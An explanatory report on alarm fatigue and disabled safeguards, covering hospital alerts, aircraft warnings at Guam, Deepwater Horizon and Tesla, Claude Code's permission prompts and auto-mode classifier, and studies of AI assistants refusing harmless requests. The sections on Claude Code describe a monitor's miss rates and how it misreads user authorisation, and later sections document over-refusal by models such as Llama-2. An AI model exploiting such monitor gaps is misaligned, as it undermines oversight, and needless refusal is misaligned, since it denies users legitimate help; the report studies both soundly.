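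You can't tell from the override rate alone whether false alarms have made people ignore warnings. The December 2025 review describes a medical centre where doctors got an average of 48 alerts per admission. Of these, 92 percent were clinically insignificant, so about four mattered. Suppose a careful doctor accepts six alerts, including those four, and a careless one accepts six at random. Both override 87.5 percent, but the careless doctor misses an average of three and a half of the four that matter. The centre later withdrew the system and redesigned it to produce 75 percent fewer alerts.

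Some alerts should never have appeared. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (2025) describes one meant for hospital admissions that went off by accident when an outpatient doctor opened the patient's record, and another that told physicians to verify a patient's home medicines before the pharmacists had done their part. Clinicians are right to override such alerts, but doing so also gives them practice in overriding.

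The reasons doctors give for overriding alerts can help separate justified overrides from harmful ones. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (2025) analysed 1,243 alerts about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. Doctors overrode 742 of them, or 60 percent. In 650 of these cases, they said they would repeat the measurement, review the chart or discuss it with the patient. If they did, most of the overrides were reasonable postponements, but a doctor in a hurry can choose a reason from a list without acting on it.

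*Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (2025) examines alerts shown to doctors who were about to prescribe common anti-inflammatory painkillers to patients whose genes make them slow to break the drugs down. Doctors overrode 882 of 2,361 alerts, or 37 percent. The rate was 60 percent for patients with a record of taking such drugs before, and the paper's figures imply a rate of only about 4 percent for the rest. Doctors may have reasoned that a patient who had already taken the drug safely could take it again. That reasoning is imperfect, since some harms build up over time, but it would mean doctors were considering the alerts rather than ignoring them.

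Doctors overrode this alert 40 percent of the time in both 2020 and 2024, and slightly less often in between. If they had been growing tired of it, the override rate should have risen.

People can also ignore one class of alert while responding to another from the same system. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (2026) describes a specialist hospital's system in which pharmacists set each alert to one of three levels. Only 1 percent of the 52,146 reminders led to an intercepted prescription, compared with 54 percent of the 68,341 warnings and 97 percent of the 3,427 mandatory alerts. The mandatory level probably leaves doctors much less choice, so its figure is weak evidence about attention. The warnings are better evidence, because over half of them led to an interception even though the same system was also issuing tens of thousands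 of reminders that doctors disregarded.

None of these figures measures how many patients were harmed by overrides. Measuring that would require following up each patient and judging whether accepting the alert would have helped.

### Coding agents that ask permission

A coding agent is an AI system that edits files and runs commands for a programmer. Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, originally required the user's approval for each command or file change by default.

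Claude Code users approved 93 percent of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97 percent, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). By June 2026, 49.5 percent of active command-line users had also written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Some of these rules allowed any command, and others allowed any Python program, which can do almost anything a shell command can. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed entirely.

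Anthropic takes the 97 percent approval rate as a sign that many users click without reading, but the rate alone does not show this. If one request in 1,000 were dangerous, a reviewer who read every request and rejected only the dangerous ones would approve 99.9 percent. Users rejected 39 percent of the plans that Claude Code proposed, so they read some of what it shows them, but a plan gives a programmer far more to disagree with than a request to list the files in a folder.

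To test whether people pay attention to permission prompts, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor. The testers knew they were taking part in a coding study, but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, rejected it. An automatic classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. The classifier blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, and testers rejected six that the classifier missed.

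Testers rejected about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. This is consistent with alert fatigue, though the testers who got through 50 prompts may have been the fastest clickers from the start. Fatigue within the session cannot explain why testers approved most of the dangerous commands early on. Some may have brought the habit with them, and others may not have recognised the danger. They were also working in a test environment, where they had nothing to lose if a file was destroyed. Programmers guarding their own work would probably do better, but the study did not measure by how much.

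### The classifier that replaced the prompts

Anthropic used these results to justify making "auto mode" the default for most individual and team subscribers. In this mode, a second AI model reviews the agent's riskier actions in place of the user. It checks shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project, but not file searches or edits inside the project.

The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot talk it into a bad decision. It first makes a quick yes-or-no judgement and errs on the side of blocking. If that first check flags an action, the classifier reasons about it at length and decides again. Anthropic tested both stages on three sets of actions:

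| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions by employees' agents) | Dangerous actions missed (52 real cases) | Data leaks missed (1,000 invented cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First check only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both checks | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second check cuts false positives to about a twentieth but lets through more than twice as many dangerous actions. Anthropic had a practical reason to accept this. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer way to do the task without interrupting the user, but after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the user has to step in. A session of harmless actions would reach 20 blocks after an average of about 235 checked actions with the first check alone, and about 5,000 with both.

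In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as authorised by the user. In one, a user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), and the classifier counted this as permission to overwrite the project's history.

The 17 percent is uncertain because it rests on 52 cases, and a standard calculation gives a plausible range of about 9 to 30 percent. Some of those cases were included because an employee had rejected the action, so a person had caught the danger. Anthropic says that switching to the classifier is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully. The classifier is an improvement for users who approve everything or have turned the checks off.

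Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user had not asked for occurred in 6.3 percent of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so different kinds of work could explain part of the gap. All of these figures come from a company with a commercial interest in agents that run for hours without stopping. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports a much worse result from an outside test, in which auto mode missed 81 percent of risky actions across 128 deliberately ambiguous tasks, partly because edits to project files bypass the classifier.

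### What experiments, logs and accident counts can show

Only an experiment can show that false alarms cause people to respond less, because the researcher has to decide who gets them. But researchers need frequent hazards to get results in an hour or two. Lees and Lee's drivers met five in 27 minutes, and Dixon's students met one in every second trial. Hazards are usually much rarer in ordinary use, so the experiments may understate the effect.

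Logs record what people do when their own work is at stake, but they show only that someone dismissed an alarm, not whether the alarm was right. Wickens and colleagues could check this because aircraft leave tracks that show how close they came to each other. There is no such record when a doctor dismisses an allergy warning, and the warning may have been reasonable even if the patient is fine.

Accident counts show that patients can die when alarms go unanswered, but not how often this happens. At 820 alarms per patient per day, a single ten-bed intensive-care unit would produce about 3 million alarms a year, while the Joint Commission's whole database contains 98 reported events over three and a half years. The database also leaves out the patients whom alarms saved, so a hospital can't use it to determine how strict its monitors should be.

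Planting a known hazard in ordinary work, as Anthropic did with its testers, avoids several of these problems. The researchers know the right answer, and one hazard among dozens of routine requests is closer to normal conditions than a failure in every second trial. There is no version, however, in which the people approving the requests have something of their own to lose.

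## When have people switched a protection off because it was a nuisance?

People sometimes go further than ignoring a protection's warnings and mute it, bypass it or turn it off, so nobody gets the next warning. US investigators and regulators have documented this on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, in thousands of Tesla cars, and at Guam's air traffic control, where it preceded a crash that killed 228 people. All three operators gave needless alarms or shutdowns as a reason. The cases differ in how long the protection stayed off and in how firmly the official findings connect its absence with harm.

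### Low-altitude warnings at Guam

The minimum safe altitude warning runs on air traffic control computers, not in the aircraft. It compares each aircraft's altitude with the terrain below and, near a runway, with the altitude expected on the approach. If an aircraft is too low, or is descending so fast that it soon will be, the controller sees and hears an alert and can warn the crew by radio.

The FAA installed the system at Guam's approach control in 1990 to cover a radius of 55 nautical miles (102 km) around the radar. Controllers there thought many of its alerts were false. Their facility proposed suppressing every alert within 54 nautical miles, and the FAA's regional office agreed. That left alerts active only in a ring one nautical mile wide at the outer edge, 3.6 percent of the original area. The suppressed area included the airport and the hills around it. NTSB's *Controlled Flight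 Into Terrain, Korean Air Flight 801* (2000), the final report on the crash that followed, and NTSB's *Guam ARTS-11A MSAW Chronology* (1997), a two-page exhibit from the same investigation, describe these events.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 1993 | Guam staff prepare the new setting as a temporary measure |
| January 1994 | The FAA's Technical Center delivers the modified software |
| February 1995 | The setting takes effect |
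| July 1995 | FAA evaluators note it in a report, for information only |
| April 1996 | New software takes over with the same setting |
| April 1997 | A second FAA evaluation does not mention it |
| 6 August 1997 | Korean Air flight 801 crashes |
| 23 August 1997 | The FAA restores the warning |

Flight 801 was a Boeing 747 arriving from Seoul at night, with rain near the airport. The radio beam that normally guides aircraft down the correct slope was out of service for repairs, so the crew had to descend in steps, checking their altitude against their distance from a beacon. They went below the prescribed altitudes and hit Nimitz Hill, about three miles from the airport. Of the 254 people on board, 228 died.

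FAA staff and investigators later simulated the flight with the warning's original settings. The approach controller would have received a visual and audible alert 64 seconds before impact, when the aircraft was descending through 1,700 feet. He had already told the crew to switch to the airport tower's frequency, so he would have had to call the tower controller, who would then have had to call the crew. The NTSB concluded that 64 seconds was enough time for both calls and for the crew to avoid the hill.

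The conclusion is plausible but not certain. The approach controller was on the line to another control centre when the alert would have begun, and he stayed on it for about eight more seconds. A second warning system, on his long-range radar display, was still working and produced a silent alert that began six seconds before the crash and continued for at least 23 seconds afterwards. He did not notice it, although the recordings show no other radio or telephone activity at that moment. An audible alert would have been harder to miss, but he would have heard it after many false ones. The captain also failed to react to warnings from the aircraft's own ground-proximity system, a failure the NTSB considered typical of fatigue. A call from the tower might have got his attention even though the automatic voice had not.

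The NTSB mainly blamed the crew, because the captain had not properly briefed or flown the approach and the other two had not checked him effectively. It also found that the FAA's "intentional inhibition" of the warning and failure to manage the system adequately contributed to the accident. *Boeing 747-300*, the FAA's own account of the accident, words the finding as "inhibition, due to reliability concerns". Both descriptions are fair, since the FAA deliberately suppressed the warning because of nuisance alerts. But when investigators asked for documents giving the reasons, the FAA could not explain its specific reasons.

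The FAA adjusted the warning's settings to reduce false alerts before restoring it. This took 17 days, whereas the temporary measure had lasted 30 months. Even after the adjustment, Guam's controllers were getting about 18 nuisance alarms a day, and the FAA was still working to reduce them. The controllers' original complaint was therefore probably justified, but the FAA could have used a much milder remedy than suppressing warnings in 96 percent of the area.

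### Alarms and shutdowns on the Deepwater Horizon

On 20 April 2010, oil and gas surged from a well in the Gulf of Mexico and exploded on the Deepwater Horizon, a floating drilling rig. Eleven of the 126 people on board died. According to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Explosion, Fire, Sinking* (2011), the crew had weakened two protections, one because it woke people up and the other because it interrupted work.

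The first was the gas alarm. When a detector found gas, it was meant to set off a sound and a light in three control rooms, where staff would send someone to investigate and decide whether to sound the general alarm for the whole rig. The chief electronics technician testified that the crew routinely set a number of detectors to "inhibited" so that false alarms would not wake people at night. These detectors still reported gas to the control panel, but no alarm sounded. The Los Angeles Times' *Safety systems were bypassed, rig worker says* (2010) names the technician as Mike Williams and adds that he had discovered the practice about a year earlier. He was told that the rig's manager supported it. He complained repeatedly, the last time three days before the explosion.

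Transocean, which owned the rig, disputed this. It told the newspaper that the rig had hundreds of fire and gas alarms, all tested and none bypassed. It said a worker on the bridge sounded the general alarm by hand because "repeated false alarms increase risk and decrease rig safety". It also released part of an inspection report from that April that had found no detectors inhibited except those being serviced (quoted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Technician for Deepwater Horizon testifies that warning system disabled*). The two accounts are hard to reconcile, though the crew could have inhibited detectors at some times and not at others. A September 2009 audit for BP, which had hired the rig, is less favourable to Transocean. It found two gas detectors and seven fire detectors out of order, and faults on the drillers' alarm panel that had made the system inoperable without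 the drillers on duty knowing.

Transocean's general argument was reasonable, and it resembles the FAA's guidance to cockpit designers on frequent false alerts. gCaptain's *USCG Deepwater Horizon Investigation Report REVIEW*, a shipping website's commentary on the investigation, notes that welding smoke or steam from a shower can set off a detector. An inhibited detector still shows its warning on the bridge's panel, so the staff there can respond without waking a hundred people.

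That arrangement depends on the bridge responding. On the night of the explosion, several gas alarms reached it. The officer on watch knew about them but did not sound the general alarm or shut down the engines, which could ignite gas if left running. Nobody had trained her to, and she knew of no procedure that required it. The U.S. Coast Guard found that an immediate shutdown might have prevented or delayed the explosions around the engine rooms. The silenced detectors therefore probably mattered less than how the bridge responded to the working ones.

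A needless engine shutdown would also have been expensive. The engines powered the thrusters that held the rig over the well, and drifting could have damaged the pipe that connected the rig to the well. This may be why the gas detectors did not stop the engines automatically, though the investigators do not give the designers' reasons. As with Uber's test car, someone the company had not prepared for the emergency had to handle it.

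The second weakened protection was an automatic power cut. One control panel for the blowout preventer, which seals a well in an emergency, stood in an enclosure with slightly higher air pressure than outside to keep gas away from the panel's electrical parts. If someone opened the enclosure's doors and the pressure fell, the system cut the panel's power, and the crew had to clear the fault and restart it. To avoid this, the crew left the power cut permanently bypassed. According to one witness, a colleague said that the bypass was already five years old and that "the entire fleet runs them in bypass".

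This remark may not have been about the panel. The U.S. Coast Guard attributes it to testimony from the chief electrician, but the Los Angeles Times, reporting on the same day's hearing, attributes it to Williams and says it was about a gas safety valve. Either way, a witness described a crew that treated a bypass as normal and was annoyed when somebody undid it. Williams said a supervisor had told him off for activating the valve.

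Investigators found only a possible link between the bypass and the explosion. If people going in and out of the drillers' cabin had let the pressure drop, gas could have reached the panel while its power was still on. But investigators could not conclusively identify the ignition source, and they thought it could have been electrical equipment elsewhere on the drill floor or near the engines. They did list the bypassing of alarms and shutdowns among the failures that made the disaster harder to prevent or limit. The finding on the explosion is much weaker than the one about Guam, partly because the evidence sank with the rig.

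The power cut was itself risky because it would have turned off a panel used to seal the well, possibly just when the crew needed it. That might have been a sound reason to want a different design, but the only reason given in the testimony is needless shutdowns.

### A day without Tesla's emergency braking

Late on Saturday 23 October 2021, Tesla sent new software to owners who were testing its driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving (Beta). The next morning customers began reporting false collision warnings and unnecessary emergency braking. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-846* (2021), which Tesla filed with NHTSA, explains the fault. Each car had two chips, and one could go into a low-power sleep while the car was parked. When it woke, the connection between the chips could fail, which made the neural networks that process the camera images run less consistently. They could then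 assign another vehicle a negative velocity, presumably as if it were moving backwards, and the car would brake to avoid it.

A car that brakes sharply for no reason may be hit from behind, so these false positives were themselves a safety defect. Within hours, Tesla stopped sending the update to more cars. On the cars that already had it, Tesla disabled collision warning and emergency braking, restored older software, or did both. By that evening its engineers had reproduced the fault and written a fix, which they tested overnight. On Monday Tesla began sending out the fix and switched the two features back on in each car that had installed it. It decided on a formal recall on Tuesday. When it filed the recall form on Friday, all but 17 of the 11,704 cars had the new software, and Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries.

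Claims Journal (2021), an insurance trade publication, reported NHTSA's account that Tesla uninstalled the new release after reports of unexpected emergency braking. That account omits Tesla's decision to accept missed hazards in some cars for about a day in order to stop false positives. Tesla made this change remotely, without the drivers having to do anything. In its filing, Tesla did not say how many cars lost the protection or mention telling their owners.

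The decision still looks right. Smith and Zhang cite a lifetime rate of rear-end crashes of 9 percent per vehicle. At that rate, all 11,704 cars together would have about 0.25 such crashes in a day, and emergency braking would prevent only some of them. The faulty software might well have caused more than that. But if Tesla had left the features off for 30 months, the same calculation gives about 230 crashes. These totals are rough because the rate is an old estimate and doesn't account for how these owners drove, but the ratio between them depends only on the length of time.

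Disabling the protection at Guam could have been just as defensible for a few weeks. Tesla's measure was temporary in practice because engineers were already working on the cause, and each car got its protection back with the repair. People had called the change at Guam temporary, but in practice it was not.

### How an organisation arrives at a weaker setting

Guam went without low-altitude warnings for two and a half years, though nobody there seems to have decided that it should. Local staff asked for relief from false alerts, the regional office approved the request, and technicians in New Jersey wrote the software. FAA rules allowed a facility to suppress the warning temporarily, with a brief written report, if its continued use would "adversely impact operational priorities". Evaluators noticed the suppression in 1995 but recorded it only for information, because the FAA had no established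 policy on operating the system and so nothing required a correction. They also noted that a new digital terrain map, due that April, had been delayed until August. The people who prepared the next software kept the existing setting. These were all routine administrative steps, and none set a date for restoring the warning.

Safety researchers call this kind of process drift. In Rozzi (2015), in *The Organisational Precursors to Human Automation Interaction Issues in Safety-Critical Domains*, a doctoral thesis, the same warning system is the main example. Rozzi traced how US agencies handled its nuisance alerts between 1977 and 2006, then studied two European air traffic providers between 1990 and 2010, and finally put his conclusions to a panel of 11 experts. He identifies three organisational conditions that affect whether users end up with a troublesome alarm:

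- what the organisation assumes the alarm is for
- whether it has the capability to deal with such problems
- how well it controls the quality of the software it gets from a manufacturer

Rozzi contrasts the NTSB, which treated the warning as a "hazard resolver", with the FAA, which treated it as an "attention director". If an alarm exists to resolve hazards, it has to reach the pilot, and suppressing it leaves a gap in the protection. If it exists to direct a controller's attention, an alarm that is repeatedly false does harm, and suppressing it can seem like an improvement. Among other changes, the agencies disagreed about whether controllers should have to pass every such alert to the pilot.

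The second condition also fits Guam, with a qualification. The FAA took almost two years, from March 1993 to February 1995, to put the suppression into service, but after a crash made the problem urgent, it adjusted the settings and restored the warning in 17 days. The FAA had been able to do this before the crash but had lacked a reason to. Rozzi's third condition fits less well, because the FAA's own Technical Center modified the software.

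Even after the warning was restored, Guam's tower did not receive audible alerts. In 1995, before the crash, the NTSB had asked the FAA to provide them to airport towers that rely on another facility's radar. In September 1999 an FAA representative said that Guam's tower was receiving them. Two weeks later an official of the company running the tower said that it was not, because the approach facility never transferred the electronic record of each flight. The FAA corrected this that October, more than two years after the crash. Nuisance alerts did not cause this failure, but it shows how an organisation can believe that a protection is working when nobody has checked.

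Rozzi's framework is qualitative and is based on a few organisations, so it can suggest where to look for drift but not how often it occurs. It does help explain why individual objections may have little effect. Williams reported the inhibited alarms to his superiors, and he said the practice came from them.

Users' habits can cause the alarms that an organisation is then tempted to suppress. The West African system gave 313 false conflict alerts in 11 months. Diack and colleagues attribute 55 of them to controllers closing a flight's record shortly before the aircraft left their airspace, probably to reduce their workload. They recommend better matching of radar with the positions that aircraft broadcast, and telling controllers to stop closing records early. That instruction could remove about a sixth of the false alerts without making the system less sensitive to real conflicts.

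### What accident files leave out

At 18 nuisance alarms a day, suppressing the warning at Guam spared controllers about 16,000 of them before the crash, which killed 228 people. If the warning would have prevented the crash, controllers would have had to dismiss roughly 70 alarms for each life saved. If it had only a one in ten chance of doing so, the figure would be about 700, and suppressing it would still look like a terrible decision.

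The comparison is unfair, however, because Guam is in the files only because an aircraft crashed there. A facility that suppressed the same warning and had no crash would have avoided thousands of alarms without any deaths. To judge the practice, an investigator would need to include those facilities and the ones that kept the warning on, where it distracted staff.

The same is true on the rig. If the entire fleet really did run with the device bypassed, then many crews worked that way for years without an explosion. Those years don't show that the bypass was safe, since a protection against rare events will seem unnecessary almost all the time. But one disaster can't show how often bypasses lead to harm. Diack and colleagues report that some of the West African controllers suppressed their alerts. Without an incident, no accident investigator had a reason to visit. Leaving the system as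 it was also had drawbacks. Of the 26 controllers surveyed, 19 said that the false alerts increased their workload and ten said that they reduced their awareness of the traffic.

Tesla's case came to light differently, through a recall, because the false braking was itself a defect. A company that quietly raised a threshold after complaints, with no defect to report, might leave no comparable record.

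Counting how often protections are off in ordinary use avoids the bias that comes from looking only at accidents. Anthropic, for example, found that a quarter of interactive sessions with its coding agent began with permission checks bypassed, though this figure doesn't show how often harm resulted. The FAA came close to such a count after the Guam crash, when it rechecked the low-altitude warning at all 193 sites that had it. The NTSB chronology lists one further fault from that check, at Fayetteville, North Carolina, where nobody had adapted the settings to a new radar. Two other sites, Aspen and Palm Springs, had kept their warnings on despite large numbers of alarms, and the FAA helped them reduce the number.

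On this evidence, suppressing nearly the whole warning area was rare. But the FAA also sent aircraft to test the warning at 23 of the sites, and at one of them, Florence in South Carolina, the crew found a suppressed area that nobody had known about. If those 23 were typical, about seven of the other 170 could have had one too, although a single discovery is a very weak basis for an estimate. The chronology gives no reason for the suppressed area at Florence, so it may have had nothing to do with nuisance alarms. The FAA did not require anyone to test the warning when a new radar came into service until September 1997.

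## Have AI assistants been loosened because they refused harmless requests?

The developer of an AI assistant can weaken a protection for every user at once by releasing a new model, whereas the FAA at Guam and the crew of the Deepwater Horizon each weakened one in a single place. In March 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released a model that refuses fewer requests and said it was responding to user feedback. It also reported that the new model did worse than the old one in tests on sexual content and self-harm. OpenAI gave different reasons for loosening other restrictions, and some newer models refuse fewer harmless requests without giving more harmful answers.

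### Why an assistant refuses a harmless request

A programmer who wants to stop a running program might ask, "How do I kill a Python process?" When asked this, Llama-2, which Meta released in 2023, declined to explain how to "harm or kill any living being, including a Python process". It added that killing a process without permission could be illegal. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, give this as an example of a model reacting to a risky word in a plainly harmless question.

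Some assistants have a separate classifier that checks requests and answers, but a model can refuse harmless requests without one. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, many of which contain the words "how to kill", so a model may also refuse a programmer who asks how to kill a process. A model that could better tell these requests apart would answer the programmer and still refuse to help with a murder.

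Interpreting requests more accurately does not help when the wording leaves the purpose unclear. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) tested o3, an earlier OpenAI model, on a technical question about setting off a small pyrotechnic charge from 25 metres away. o3 answered in full when the question read like an engineering exercise but refused when it began "Tell me how to light a pyrogen at a distance", although both versions asked for the same information. The person asking might be preparing a firework display or building a bomb, so a filter that can only answer or refuse must either turn away display operators or help bomb-makers.

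### How researchers measure over-refusal

XSTest, which Paul Röttger and colleagues published in 2023, contains 250 handwritten prompts that sound dangerous but are harmless. It also includes unsafe prompts of similar form, so a model cannot do well by answering everything.

Writing prompts by hand is slow, so for OR-Bench (2024), Justin Cui and colleagues had a language model generate harmless prompts from toxic seed words, then had several other models check that the results were harmless. This gave them about 80,000 prompts, but AI models decided what counted as harmless.

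Researchers then count refusals. The simplest method is to search each answer for phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot", but this misses partial refusals, in which the assistant answers half the question and lectures the user about the rest. Newer studies usually have another AI model judge each answer.

### Measuring both errors together

A low refusal rate is easy to achieve by answering everything, so Al Hasan and Biswas measured over-refusal and harmful answers in the same 21 models. All were open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The researchers used XSTest, OR-Bench and two other test sets, and collected more than 7 million answers. These are some of the OR-Bench results:

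| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts answered harmfully |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 10.4% | 0.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.1% | 0.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.7% | 0.5% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.3% | 4.4% |
| Qwen-1.5-7B | 0.9% | 4.3% |
| Qwen-2-7B | 2.9% | 0.3% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.3% | 29.7% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.7% | 11.7% |

Across the 21 models, the rate of refusing harmless prompts had almost no correlation (−0.03) with the rate of giving harmful answers to harmful ones. Airavata, an Indian model, refused two in five harmless prompts and gave harmful answers to more than a tenth of the harmful ones. Each model still faces a trade-off between false positives and misses, but the models also differ in how accurately they separate harmful prompts from harmless ones, which hides the trade-off in comparisons between them.

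Qwen's generations show both patterns. Between Qwen-1.5 and Qwen-2, harmful answers fell and needless refusals rose, which looks like a stricter threshold. Qwen-2.5 then cut the refusals without giving more harmful answers, which looks like better discrimination. Llama-3.1 refused a third as many harmless prompts as Llama-3, and the rise in harmful answers was too small to distinguish from chance. Llama-3.3 almost stopped refusing harmless prompts but gave harmful answers to 4.4 percent of the harmful ones. It is also a much larger model, so Meta's training may not be the only reason for the change. Al Hasan and Biswas conclude, mainly from another test set, that each family's behaviour is stable across generations, but the Llama figures here fit that conclusion poorly.

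The audit gave developers a more reliable measure of over-refusal, which annoys users, than of harmful answers, which users rarely report. Two AI judges from different families agreed almost perfectly about how often each model over-refused, with a correlation of 0.99. Their estimates of harmful answers had a correlation of only 0.36, because they disagreed about borderline cases such as harmful content with a disclaimer.

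Needless refusals also affect some groups more than others. Llama-3.1-8B refused 16 percent of harmless prompts that mentioned Jewish people, and Llama-3-8B refused to respond to someone who wrote that they were proud to be Jewish. Another model, Airavata, gave harmful answers to 9 percent of hostile prompts about mental disability.

The audit uses only English prompts and includes none of the leading commercial assistants. Most of its models date from 2023 and 2024, so it is better evidence about how the two errors relate than about how often current assistants refuse.

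### How safety training causes needless refusals

Developers often teach a model to refuse by fine-tuning it on dangerous requests paired with polite refusals. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, studied why this training also makes models refuse harmless requests. They trained three small models on 20,000 ordinary exchanges and 1,000 refusals. The two larger models then responded safely to over 90 percent of harmful prompts, but the refusal rate for harmless prompts that sounded dangerous rose above 20 percent.

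Each training example slightly changes the model's parameters, which also changes its answers to other prompts. Lu and colleagues express the effect approximately as:

change in the chance of refusing x′ ∝ K(x′, x)

When two prompts would move a model's parameters in similar ways, teaching the model to refuse one also teaches it to refuse the other. Lu and colleagues found that this similarity was high between dangerous prompts and harmless prompts that resemble them, and that it barely changed during safety training, so the training raised refusals of both together. Early in training, the model had about a 10 percent chance of refusing even an ordinary request to describe a hurricane.

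The proposed remedy adds a stage before ordinary safety training. This stage uses 250 harmless prompts from XSTest and 500 dangerous ones to adjust the model until its internal representations of the two groups are further apart. On OR-Bench, Qwen2.5-7B with the added stage answered 71 percent of harmless prompts, up from 34 percent, and handled 94 percent of harmful prompts safely, down from 95 percent. Llama-3-8B answered 85 percent of harmless prompts, up from 59 percent, and handled 91 percent of harmful prompts safely, down from 93 percent.

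Simply adding the harmless prompts to the safety training helped less. It raised the share Qwen2.5-7B answered to 53 percent but did not raise Llama-3-8B's. The extra stage, however, lowered Llama-3-8B's score on one general-knowledge test from 45 to 39 percent.

SCANS, an older method that adjusts a model's internal signals while it answers, shows why both wrongful refusals and unsafe answers need measuring. With SCANS, the smallest model answered 87 percent of harmless OR-Bench prompts, slightly more than the 83 percent it answered with the new method. But the share of harmful prompts it handled safely fell from 72 to 65 percent with SCANS and rose to 81 percent with the new method, so part of SCANS's gain came from a looser threshold for refusing.

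Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, looked for the cause in the wording of the training answers. A typical one opens with a stock apology, such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that", and then explains what is wrong with the request. Kim and Kim separated the two parts and trained copies of the same models on different versions, using 256 safety examples each time. For Llama-3.1-8B, the results were:

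| Training answers contained | Harmless XSTest prompts answered | Harmful prompts answered (MaliciousInstruct test) |
|---|---|---|
| Apology and reason | 39% | 2% |
| Apology only | 48% | 2% |
| Reason only | 71% | 6% |
| Reason only, naming the requested act | 80% | 5% |
| "Thank you for asking!" and reason | 44% | 4% |

The last row suggests that the repeated opening causes much of the damage, even when it contains no refusal. Because every safety answer starts with the same words, the model learns to produce them whenever a prompt contains a familiar risky word. In another test, Kim and Kim kept the apology only in the answers to training prompts that contained the word "shoot". The model then answered 72 percent of harmless questions about shooting, such as where to take a good photo, compared with 88 percent when no training answer had an apology. Its answers to questions containing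 "kill" or "drug" hardly changed.

Kim and Kim call the safety of the reason-only models comparable, which is fair but slightly generous. The share of harmful prompts that the model answered rose from 2 to 6 percent on one test, though it stayed at 2 percent on another and was about the same on four sets of prompts designed to trick the model. The tradeoff is still good. If one risky-sounding request in 100 is truly harmful, moving from the first row of the table to the fourth would spare users about 1,350 needless refusals for each extra harmful answer.

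Both teams worked with small models and a few hundred or a thousand safety examples. Neither showed that the same changes would work in a leading commercial assistant, which is trained on much more data and in more stages.

### Partial answers instead of refusals

OpenAI changed its safety training with GPT-5 in August 2025. Yuan and colleagues, who worked on the change, argue that a model that judges the request turns away legitimate researchers and also helps people who hide their purpose well. They trained GPT-5 to judge its own answer instead, and to give as much help as is safe.

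During training, one grader scores an answer's safety, s, and another its helpfulness, h, each from 0 to 1. The model's reward is h × s. An answer that explains exactly how to set off the charge might be very helpful, but if s is 0, the reward is 0. A bare "I can't help with that" is perfectly safe but scores close to 0 for helpfulness, so its reward is also close to 0. An answer that gives general guidance and points to the proper manuals might score 0.6 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.6. On the fireworks question, GPT-5 was stricter than o3 and withheld the figures o3 had supplied, but it recommended the manufacturer's data and the fire-safety standards and offered to draft a checklist for suppliers.

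OpenAI also rewrote its policy on wrongdoing, which had required the model to refuse anything that resembled a request for criminal advice. The test is now whether the answer would make harm materially easier to commit, so the model may outline common methods of car theft but not give a working procedure. This change narrows the filter's scope, but it weakens the filter only if more harm gets through.

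In OpenAI's tests, its new safety training generally did not make models less safe than training them to refuse. In one comparison, OpenAI trained two versions of a model that differed only in the type of safety training. Human reviewers rated 90 percent of the new version's answers safe, against 87 percent for the refusal-trained one. They found the new version more helpful in 53 percent of comparisons and the other in 30 percent, with the rest tied. The reviewers did not see OpenAI's policy, so the company could not have improved its safety score just by permitting more. The gap in safety is small, though, and an automatic grader found that the new version gave slightly more unsafe answers to openly malicious requests about wrongdoing. Yuan and colleagues think those extra failures were mostly mild.

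GPT-5 also made less serious mistakes than o3. Of GPT-5's unsafe answers to questions related to biological weapons, 15 percent carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 43 percent of o3's. GPT-5 is more capable in general, so the training method does not explain the whole difference.

False positives were one of OpenAI's stated reasons for this change, but unlike at Guam, OpenAI changed what the assistant does in doubtful cases instead of letting them all through. OpenAI's public summary, *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, presents needless refusals and dangerous answers as two results of the same all-or-nothing choice. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of similar work by other researchers on refusals that include an explanation and suggest safer alternatives.

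### When OpenAI relaxed its restrictions

In October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT would fulfil requests it had previously blocked. Axios' *OpenAI says yes to "erotica" for adult users* (2025) quotes him as saying that the company had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" out of caution about mental health. He said OpenAI had since mitigated the serious problems and had new tools, so it could safely relax the restrictions in most cases. Starting around December, verified adults would be able to get erotica.

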